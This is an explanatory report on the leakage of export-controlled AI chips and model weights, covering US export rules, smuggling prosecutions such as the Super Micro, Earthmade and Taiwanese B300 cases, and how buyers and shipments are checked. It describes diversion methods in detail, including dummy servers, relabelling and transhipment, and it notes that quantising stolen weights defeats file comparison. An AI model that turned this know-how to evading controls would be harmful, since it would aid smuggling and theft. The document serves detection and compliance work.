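# How Controlled AI Chips and Model Weights Leak, and How Leaks Are Detected

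## What is controlled, and how a chip differs from a file

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples, and most buyers receive them already mounted in servers. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. An advanced model has billions or more, and anyone who has the file containing them and enough chips can run the model. The US government restricts the export of the most powerful chips. A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, and customers send it questions over the internet. The developer's own security is the main protection for that model's weights.

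A leak occurs when a controlled chip or a copy of controlled weights reaches someone not authorised to hold it. A leaked chip provides computing power, while a leaked weights file provides a model that has already been trained. A thief who takes the file avoids the cost of training, which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs some knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which an expert might work out from the weights.

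### The rules on chips

US chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations give each controlled item a classification number and set out which destinations, buyers and uses require a licence. On 7 October 2022, BIS brought advanced chips and computers that contain them under this system (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, October 2023) tightened the limits and broadened their scope.

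Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. An exporter that wants to sell H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence, just as it would for a delivery to Shanghai. The government later dropped an overlapping rule, which created some doubt about this requirement. The agency confirmed the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. "D:5" is the agency's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

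US policy on sales to China itself has changed several times. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for that chip too, then lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a faster class of chip, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. TPP is the agency's measure of speed, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 scores about 16,000.

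The United States attached heavy conditions to H200 sales to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to US customers, third-party testing in the United States, customer screening by the Chinese buyer and a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell the newer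 Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

This history affects how to judge whether a chip found in China leaked. An H20 or H200 may have arrived lawfully, and only the paperwork can show whether it did. A B200 has no licensed route into the country, so its presence there is by itself strong evidence of a leak. An open advertisement doesn't indicate whether a chip leaked because, as Epoch AI notes, Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls.

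The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main parts for chip sellers. One is a control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The other is a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion means sending a legally sold chip on to a buyer or country for which nobody holds a licence. Buyers in those five countries with a US head office or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where the covered chips now need a licence whoever the buyer is, up from about 40. BIS applies a presumption of approval to most sales to the United Arab Emirates.

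### The rule on weights, and its repeal

US export law listed model weights for less than two years, and the controls on them were never applied in practice. The Biden administration introduced them on 15 January 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Exporting such weights would have required a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial for most. The rule also covered weights made in other countries if they were trained on equipment subject to US export law.

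Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes wide exemptions. The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, so this threshold would have risen whenever someone published a larger model. A company could also train a published model further in private, provided that the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the training operations, whichever was higher. The agency acknowledged that it knew of no existing model that met the criteria for control, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

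Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and officials were told not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The announcement did not repeal the rule, and after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, the law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that they had to weigh the risk of ignoring it themselves. It was not formally repealed until the rule of November 2026, which removed 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026; Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

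The repeal has a limited effect on theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. The listing would mostly have governed lawful transfers, such as a developer copying its weights to a data centre abroad, though it would also have given prosecutors one more charge to bring after a theft.

The developer's own security is the main protection for weights today. It controls who may read the file, which machines hold it, and what leaves the network. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free read access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. US law also makes it a crime to steal trade secrets or break into computers. A trade secret keeps its legal status only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so careless security also weakens the developer's legal claim. A few newer laws address weights more directly.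 California's 2025 frontier-AI act requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but neither restricts where a developer may send the file.

### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when someone obtains a chip or a weights file without permission. Many events reported as leaks or loopholes don't qualify, either because no one obtained a chip or file or because the recipient had permission.

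A company in China can rent computing time on chips in another country, such as in a Malaysian data centre. It sends programs and data over the internet and gets results back, while the chips stay in the data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised for years that its regulations did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described such rental as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks.

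The November rule narrowed the permission. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work as one system count together. If a centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the agency presumes that the exporter knew. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Rental below the limit remains lawful. Rental of any size also remains lawful if it serves only a commercial recommender system, such as an online shop's product suggestions, once the exporter has reported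 it.

Unlicensed rental above the threshold is illegal, but it is not a leak in the ordinary sense because the customer never holds a chip. The agency's legal wording blurs this distinction by treating a switch from a permitted to a forbidden use as a "transfer" of the hardware, even if nobody moves it. The agency also maintains that an older provision already applied wherever a Chinese company was the buyer behind an export, or took more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale doubts that existing statute supports the whole rule, since the agency had pressed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not enacted. An auditor does best to record where the chips are separately from who uses them, because a data centre can comply on one count and not the other.

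Theft of login credentials can similarly be confused with theft of weights. A customer reaches a hosted model with a password or an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Thieves find such keys, for instance in program code that someone posted online by mistake, and then use the model or sell access to it while the account's owner pays. Security specialists call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". The thief gets only the model's answers. The weights stay on the provider's machines, the developer's safeguards still apply to each request, and the access ends when somebody cancels the key.

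The developer can also still see what users do. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, which it could do because the models run on a system it oversees. Signs of LLMjacking include a bill that jumps overnight or requests from unfamiliar places, while a large file leaving the network would point to a leak of the weights. However, a thief with enough stolen access can train another model on the answers (distillation), which copies the model's abilities but not its weights. Credentials for the machines that store the weights are far more dangerous than a customer's key because they can give access to the file itself.

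Model weights that their owner publishes deliberately have not leaked, even though anyone can download the file, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have released some of theirs. RAND concludes that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. If an owner shares weights with only a few selected partners, a file that spreads beyond them has leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

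### A chip beside a file

A chip is a single object with a serial number, and it can be in only one place, so an inspector can notice if it is missing from its recorded location. Sometimes a count is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established where the other 50,000 are, or that they were moved unlawfully.

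Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. The owner can learn of it from traces of the copying, such as an access log or a burst of traffic, or from the copy when it turns up somewhere else. If the owner misses both, the theft may never be discovered.

A smuggler who wants twice the computing power has to buy and move twice the hardware, whereas copying a file takes only disk space. Epoch AI's figures for one alleged smuggling scheme, $2.5 billion for about 80,000 chips, work out to roughly $31,000 per chip, including the server. A defender who stops nine out of ten chip shipments cuts the smuggler's computing power by about 90%, but one who stops nine out of ten attempts to copy the weights still loses the model, because a single success gives the thief all of it.

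A plain copy is also identical to its source, bit for bit, so it works equally well and contains nothing to show which came first. A thief can also shrink the file by rounding its parameters (the learned numbers). Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and rounding them all to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size with some loss of quality. The smaller file is quicker to move, and its bytes no longer match the original's, so a simple file comparison will not reveal that it is a copy.

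The owner of a stolen model also cannot recall copies of it. Customs officers can seize a chip, and its manufacturer can refuse to service it, but a takedown demand can only remove a file from a public website, not from private disks. Both chips and models do become outdated. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, and a stolen model falls behind as its developer trains better ones.

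Size is where the file helps the defender. RAND assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent than the theft of, say, a design document that an engineer could carry out in memory. The arithmetic is simple. Multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight to get bytes; then divide by the memory of one chip, 80 GB for an H100, and round up. For a model of one trillion parameters:

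| Bits per parameter | File size | 80 GB chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Someone who steals a trillion-parameter model but has no AI chips gains little, so the controls on chips also give weights some protection.

This protection is weaker than the table may suggest. Servers with eight H100s are a standard product, and each has 640 GB of chip memory, enough for the 4-bit copy with some room to spare. A user who accepts slow answers can keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory. A model a tenth of the size, at 4 bits per parameter, fills 50 GB and fits on a single chip. A thief can also rent the chips. Seven H100s total about 112,000 TPP, less than 1% of the amount at which the November rule requires a licence for rental to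 Chinese companies. Export controls do get in the way of a thief who wants to serve millions of users or train the model much further, because either takes far more chips.

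## How chips are diverted: the routes shown in court cases

In the court cases of 2025 and 2026, smugglers bought controlled AI chips from manufacturers or distributors and lied about where the chips were going. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan describe much the same sequence each time. A company acceptable to the seller places the order, and someone gives false information about the end user, the organisation that will operate the chips. The chips then travel through a third country to a customer in China.

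Most of the charges described here are still unproven. The cases also cover only schemes that investigators caught, which may be clumsier than the ones they missed.

### One order of 27 servers

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in enough detail to follow it through all four stages.

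It began with a purchase order to a US manufacturer for 27 servers containing H100s, for about $7.6 million. That is roughly $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. Such an order would not necessarily look odd, since Earthmade was a computer company. The manufacturer then has a record of the model, quantity and price, and normally the serial numbers, which could later link a server found in China to the original sale.

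Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents stating that their purchases were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. These documents are useful evidence because investigators can check them by asking the named users to show them the servers.

A packing list, the itemised sheet that travels with a shipment, showed the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The list may well be accurate, because in this kind of scheme the servers do go to the third country first. Freight forwarders, the firms that arrange transport and customs paperwork, then allegedly took the servers on to China. The evidence for this includes an email in which one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

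For the sales in China, two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Shipping companies usually earn money by carrying goods and don't pay for the goods, so a bank or an auditor would have had reason to ask about these payments. The payments don't show who ended up with the servers, but an FBI official said in the Justice Department's announcement that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

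### Why a sale to Malaysia could be lawful

At the time, the Commerce Department required a licence to ship this hardware to China, but not to Malaysia or Singapore. A Malaysian company could therefore buy 27 H100 servers from California and run them in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, provided its head office was not in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

US export law still applies to a server after it leaves the United States. The licence requirement covers both the original export and re-export, which means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian company sold its servers to a customer in Shanghai a year later, it would need a US licence, just as a seller in California would.

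The first shipment is lawful only if the stated destination is genuine. The regulations treat a shipment that merely passes through a country as an export to its final destination. A seller who ships servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur for forwarding to China is therefore exporting them to China, and needs a licence before they leave.

Prosecutors rely heavily on emails, messages and payments because the same packing list could accompany an honest sale or a crime, depending on what the people involved planned. The email about Lui's 27 servers is stronger evidence of where they went than of what he intended, because someone else wrote it after the servers had shipped.

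Under the November 2026 rule, new shipments to Malaysia or Singapore generally need a licence, so anyone reviewing a sale has to apply the rules in force on the day of shipment.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. In 2024 and 2025, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of its servers. US prosecutors say this buyer, which they call Company-1, was passing servers to customers in China, and that one of Super Micro's founders helped arrange it.

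The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and it became public two days later. The case number is 1:26-cr-00100-ER (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

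Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 to place the orders. The defendants and those executives then prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Although Company-1 was outside China, they needed these records to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, because Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers internally.

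Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 elsewhere in South-East Asia, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them. These messages link the purchases to the resales, which shipping papers could not do.

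The charges do not name Company-1 or the Chinese customers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, describes Company-1 as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort and names Alibaba as one of several end customers. Alibaba has denied receiving the banned hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

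The Justice Department's summary gives $2.5 billion as the value of everything Company-1 bought, though press reports often give it as the value of the servers diverted. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of the servers went to China, but the amount they specify is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. If the allegations are right, the value of the diverted servers is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

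To hide from inspectors that the real servers were gone, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

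A sticker is therefore weak evidence that the machine under it is the one the manufacturer sold. Storing the servers in a warehouse should also have raised suspicion, because AI servers lose value quickly and a genuine end user has little reason to buy billions of dollars' worth and leave them in boxes.

### The Taiwanese case

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over a plan to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip. The case is much smaller than Super Micro's, but it shows in more detail what the seller's checks were and how they failed.

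Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports the checks that prosecutors described. A buyer had to be on a list of Nvidia-approved customers and could not resell the servers. The buyer also had to document who would use the servers and for what, so that Nvidia and Super Micro could verify this information. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

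The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. Prosecutors have not disclosed how it got onto Nvidia's list. According to the Taipei Times (2026), false end-user documents stated that the servers would run in a rented facility in Taiwan. The facility belonged to Chief Telecom, which lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, and the defendants allegedly knew this and hid it. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang (not the Steven Chang in the American case), then asked Nvidia to approve the order and claimed that the required verification was complete. Super Micro agreed to the sale on that basis.

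The servers were to go out in three transactions:

| Transaction | Servers | What happened, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | The original buyer could not pay, so a distributor's chief executive found one in China |
| Second | 64 | Delivered to China together with the first 2: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly |
| Third | 64 | 8 reached China through Japan and Hong Kong; Taiwan stopped the other 56 |

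Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to receive servers, and that some allegedly created fake websites. The last 56 servers were also meant for a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and held them. Customs caught what the sellers' checks had missed, perhaps because its officers did not rely on what anyone involved in the sale told them.

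Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers that reached China. That is about $286,000 per server, close to what Earthmade allegedly paid for a server with the much older H100, so the $21.2 million is probably his share of the proceeds and not the full resale price. In Taiwan, the head of an electronics company allegedly issued four false invoices to Albatron, the distributor in the case, to disguise where proceeds had gone. About NT$39 million left Albatron through these invoices.

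The main charges are breach of trust and document forgery. Both concern lies told in Taiwan, so prosecutors can apparently win without asking a Taiwanese court to enforce US export law. Investigators can therefore treat a false end-user document as a possible crime in itself, as well as a clue to the smuggling.

### Small resellers

Several American cases involve much simpler operations. The best documented is the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan who has pleaded guilty along with his company, Hao Global. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, from Covering Katy News, describes how Hsu founded the company in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024. It then began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Over about seven months, it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of the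 chips.

Hsu lied at a different stage from that in the Super Micro case. His supplier was in the United States, so the sale itself needed no export licence. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a licence, then shipped the chips abroad under false descriptions. The first batch, worth $10.8 million, left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 labelled "Computer Servers" and continued to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped a later shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

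Companies and people with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company, wired more than $50 million to Hao Global, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hao Global had almost no assets and could not have bought the chips without this money, so its customers apparently paid first. A resale can therefore leave a financial trace before the chips leave the United States. A supplier might have stopped the scheme at the start by asking where a dormant company got $50 million.

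Two other men have alleged ties to the same logistics company. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong of hiring workers at a New Jersey warehouse to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the workers swap labels in May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled goods and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. In a separate case, Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) describes four men accused of using a sham property business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia.

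A small reseller tends to look suspicious because it has no history in the trade and no use for the chips, and a check of its address or accounts can show this before the sale. Company-1, however, could plausibly have needed its servers, especially if Bloomberg is right about its role in Thailand's AI programme, so an investigator would have had to find out whether it still had them.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China over the whole scheme, roughly a tenth of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Earthmade falls in between in scale. It was a working computer business, and prosecutors say it moved more than $300 million worth of servers using false documents and forwarders. No one at a manufacturer is charged alongside Lui.

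### What insiders add

In the Hsu and Lui cases, outsiders allegedly deceived the companies that sold to them. In the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases, prosecutors say people inside the selling companies helped with the schemes.

Insiders help most by approving orders. Nvidia and Super Micro had rules that could have caught Flying Tiger, and prosecutors call the two companies' controls "rigorous". But head office relied on local staff to report whether the checks had been done. The Nvidia manager was the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs", according to the prosecutors' document quoted by the Associated Press. After he allegedly vouched for the site, its lack of a power supply no longer blocked the order.

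Insiders also know who has servers and who wants them. A sales manager surnamed Wang at Super Micro's Taiwan branch allegedly told the head of a trading company about the Flying Tiger servers, and that man helped find another Chinese buyer. Wang then allegedly agreed to share the proceeds with a fellow sales manager surnamed Lin. In the American case, the insiders were senior enough to tell the buyer what to order.

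Accomplices outside the manufacturers can be just as useful. The Taiwanese defendants include a project manager at Chief Telecom and the head of a customs-clearance firm. If the allegations are true, someone checking the order could have called the data centre and received a false confirmation from a real employee. To learn the truth, they would have had to ask someone with no part in the deal or examine physical evidence, such as the site's electricity supply.

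Insiders also leave evidence, because a company's systems record who approved an order and who vouched for a customer. According to Tom's Hardware, Super Micro says it gave Taiwanese investigators access to the workstations and devices of the employees under investigation.

How far the companies were victims is still disputed. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Super Micro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct broke the company's policies and evaded its controls. But the company received the revenue from Company-1's orders, and the US Attorney in Manhattan said that the defendants had acted to "drive sales". Shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Even if the company did nothing wrong, sales staff gain when an order goes through,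 so their assurance about a customer should carry little weight unless somebody else has checked it.

### Pleas and convictions so far

A US Attorney described Hsu's conviction in November 2025 as the first in an AI chip diversion case. In the Super Micro case, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors. It is not known whether he has agreed to testify. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors must still prove what Liaw and Chang knew and did.

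Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. A trade-press article, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), reports that it has moved to March 2027 because of a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might bear on Liaw's defence. No official source has confirmed this account of the delay.

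| Defendant | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Both pleaded guilty to smuggling; Hsu's sentencing set for 18 February 2026 | Covering Katy News; KEDT |
| Willy Sun | Pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 | The Indian Express; Tom's Hardware |
| Wally Liaw | Pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026; free on a $5 million bond | Bloomberg; Tom's Hardware |
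| Steven Chang | Fugitive | Tom's Hardware |
| Greg Lui | Arrested on 1 October 2026 on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Los Angeles Times |
| Nine defendants in Taiwan | Indicted on 24 August 2026; prosecutors want five-year sentences for four of them, including the Nvidia manager | Associated Press |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | Charged and in custody as of December 2025 | Covering Katy News |
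| Four men in the Tampa case | Charged in November 2025 | Bloomberg |

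## Checking buyers, shipments and installed chips

A diversion is easiest to stop before the sale, when the seller can refuse the order. After that, someone has to track the chips while they are being shipped and count them in person once they are installed. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, has been through most of these checks, with conflicting results.

### Who the buyer is

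A seller usually begins by looking up the buyer on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The search takes minutes, but it catches only buyers the government has already listed. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not list it until 23 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026), so a seller who searched for the company in between would not have found it.

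The department therefore expects sellers to look further. Its "know your customer" guidance, which is part of the export regulations, describes warning signs that a seller should resolve before shipping. The buyer may have little business background, order a product that does not fit its line of work, or be reluctant to say what the product is for. It may also name a freight forwarder as the final destination or decline routine installation and maintenance. In May 2025 the department added guidance telling AI chip sellers to check when a customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its data centre has the power, cooling and space for the order. A warning sign is not proof, but a seller who deliberately avoids learning the truth can still be liable.

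Megaspeed had several of these signs. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that it split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It held $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, and Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days after a change of ownership, according to Thairath Online. By November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times that cash balance. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. A young cloud company can lawfully buy more than it has in the bank if investors or customers pay in advance, but a seller should then ask who those investors or customers are.

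Ownership takes longer to check, because the registered shareholder may not be the person who ultimately benefits. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners ran it entirely from outside China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, though this finding and Nvidia's statement could both be true.

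This work needs people who can read company registers in several countries. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees are on its trade compliance team. The November 2026 rule adds to this work by requiring suppliers and data centres to scrutinise who owns and controls their customers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

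### Whether the order fits the site

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so you can estimate how much electricity an order of chips will need. A thousand H100s need about 1.25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported would need about 170 megawatts at the H100's rate, and more than that because many were newer chips that use more power. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

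A seller can catch a buyer who has nowhere to run the chips by asking for the lease and the electricity contract, then confirming them with the landlord and the power company. This check costs little. Four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a think-tank researcher, that the company already checked customers' power supply, place of incorporation, backers and any Chinese owners. The Business Times quotes Allen as saying that the executives "claimed to have a compliance regime that made smuggling impossible".

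In the Taiwanese case the site lacked power, but the order went through because an Nvidia manager allegedly vouched for it. A buyer with a real data centre can also show the same empty halls to two sellers. Each order will fit on its own, so a seller should also ask how much other equipment is due to go into the same space.

### What the end-user statement is worth

In an end-user statement, the buyer states who will run the chips and where, and usually promises not to resell them. The buyer only has to sign it. The statement is useful mainly because it gives the seller specific claims to verify.

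*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how little work faking a buyer may take. US authorities allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. They allegedly faked end-user certifications and used phony buyers in Thailand. When one of them remarked in a group chat that another company had a convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, a second allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

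One company's compliance controls stopped that order and a later attempt to buy 500 servers. Prosecutors have not named the company. Its staff cannot have relied on the certificate alone, since it contained the information the buyers wanted it to contain.

Sellers are likely to collect more of these documents. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its indirect as well as direct sales to Megaspeed. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) predicts that manufacturers will respond by asking distributors and resellers to supply more end-user paperwork, and to supply it faster. The extra paperwork will help only if someone contacts the named end user, using contact details found independently of the buyer.

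### Following the shipment

Shipping and customs records show whether goods reached the stated country and whether similar goods left it soon afterwards. Private companies compile and sell these records, so searching them is fairly cheap. C4ADS used them to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, close to the price of one eight-chip server.

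Trade records also cast doubt on Nvidia's account of its block on Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's spokesman said that the Commerce Department had since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Much of Megaspeed's equipment came through server makers, in particular Aivres, a US subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur, so a block by Nvidia does little unless those companies apply it too.

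Customs records depend on what the shipper declares, so a false description can hide chips from a search of the records. They also leave a gap when a country does not control goods passing through it. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the Malaysian trade ministry never gave one to Megaspeed's local subsidiary. If customs officers find that any of the subsidiary's AI chips left the country after the requirement began, they can show a breach of Malaysian law without proving where the chips ended up. In the United States, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed that owners notify the government whenever a controlled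 chip is exported, re-exported or sold.

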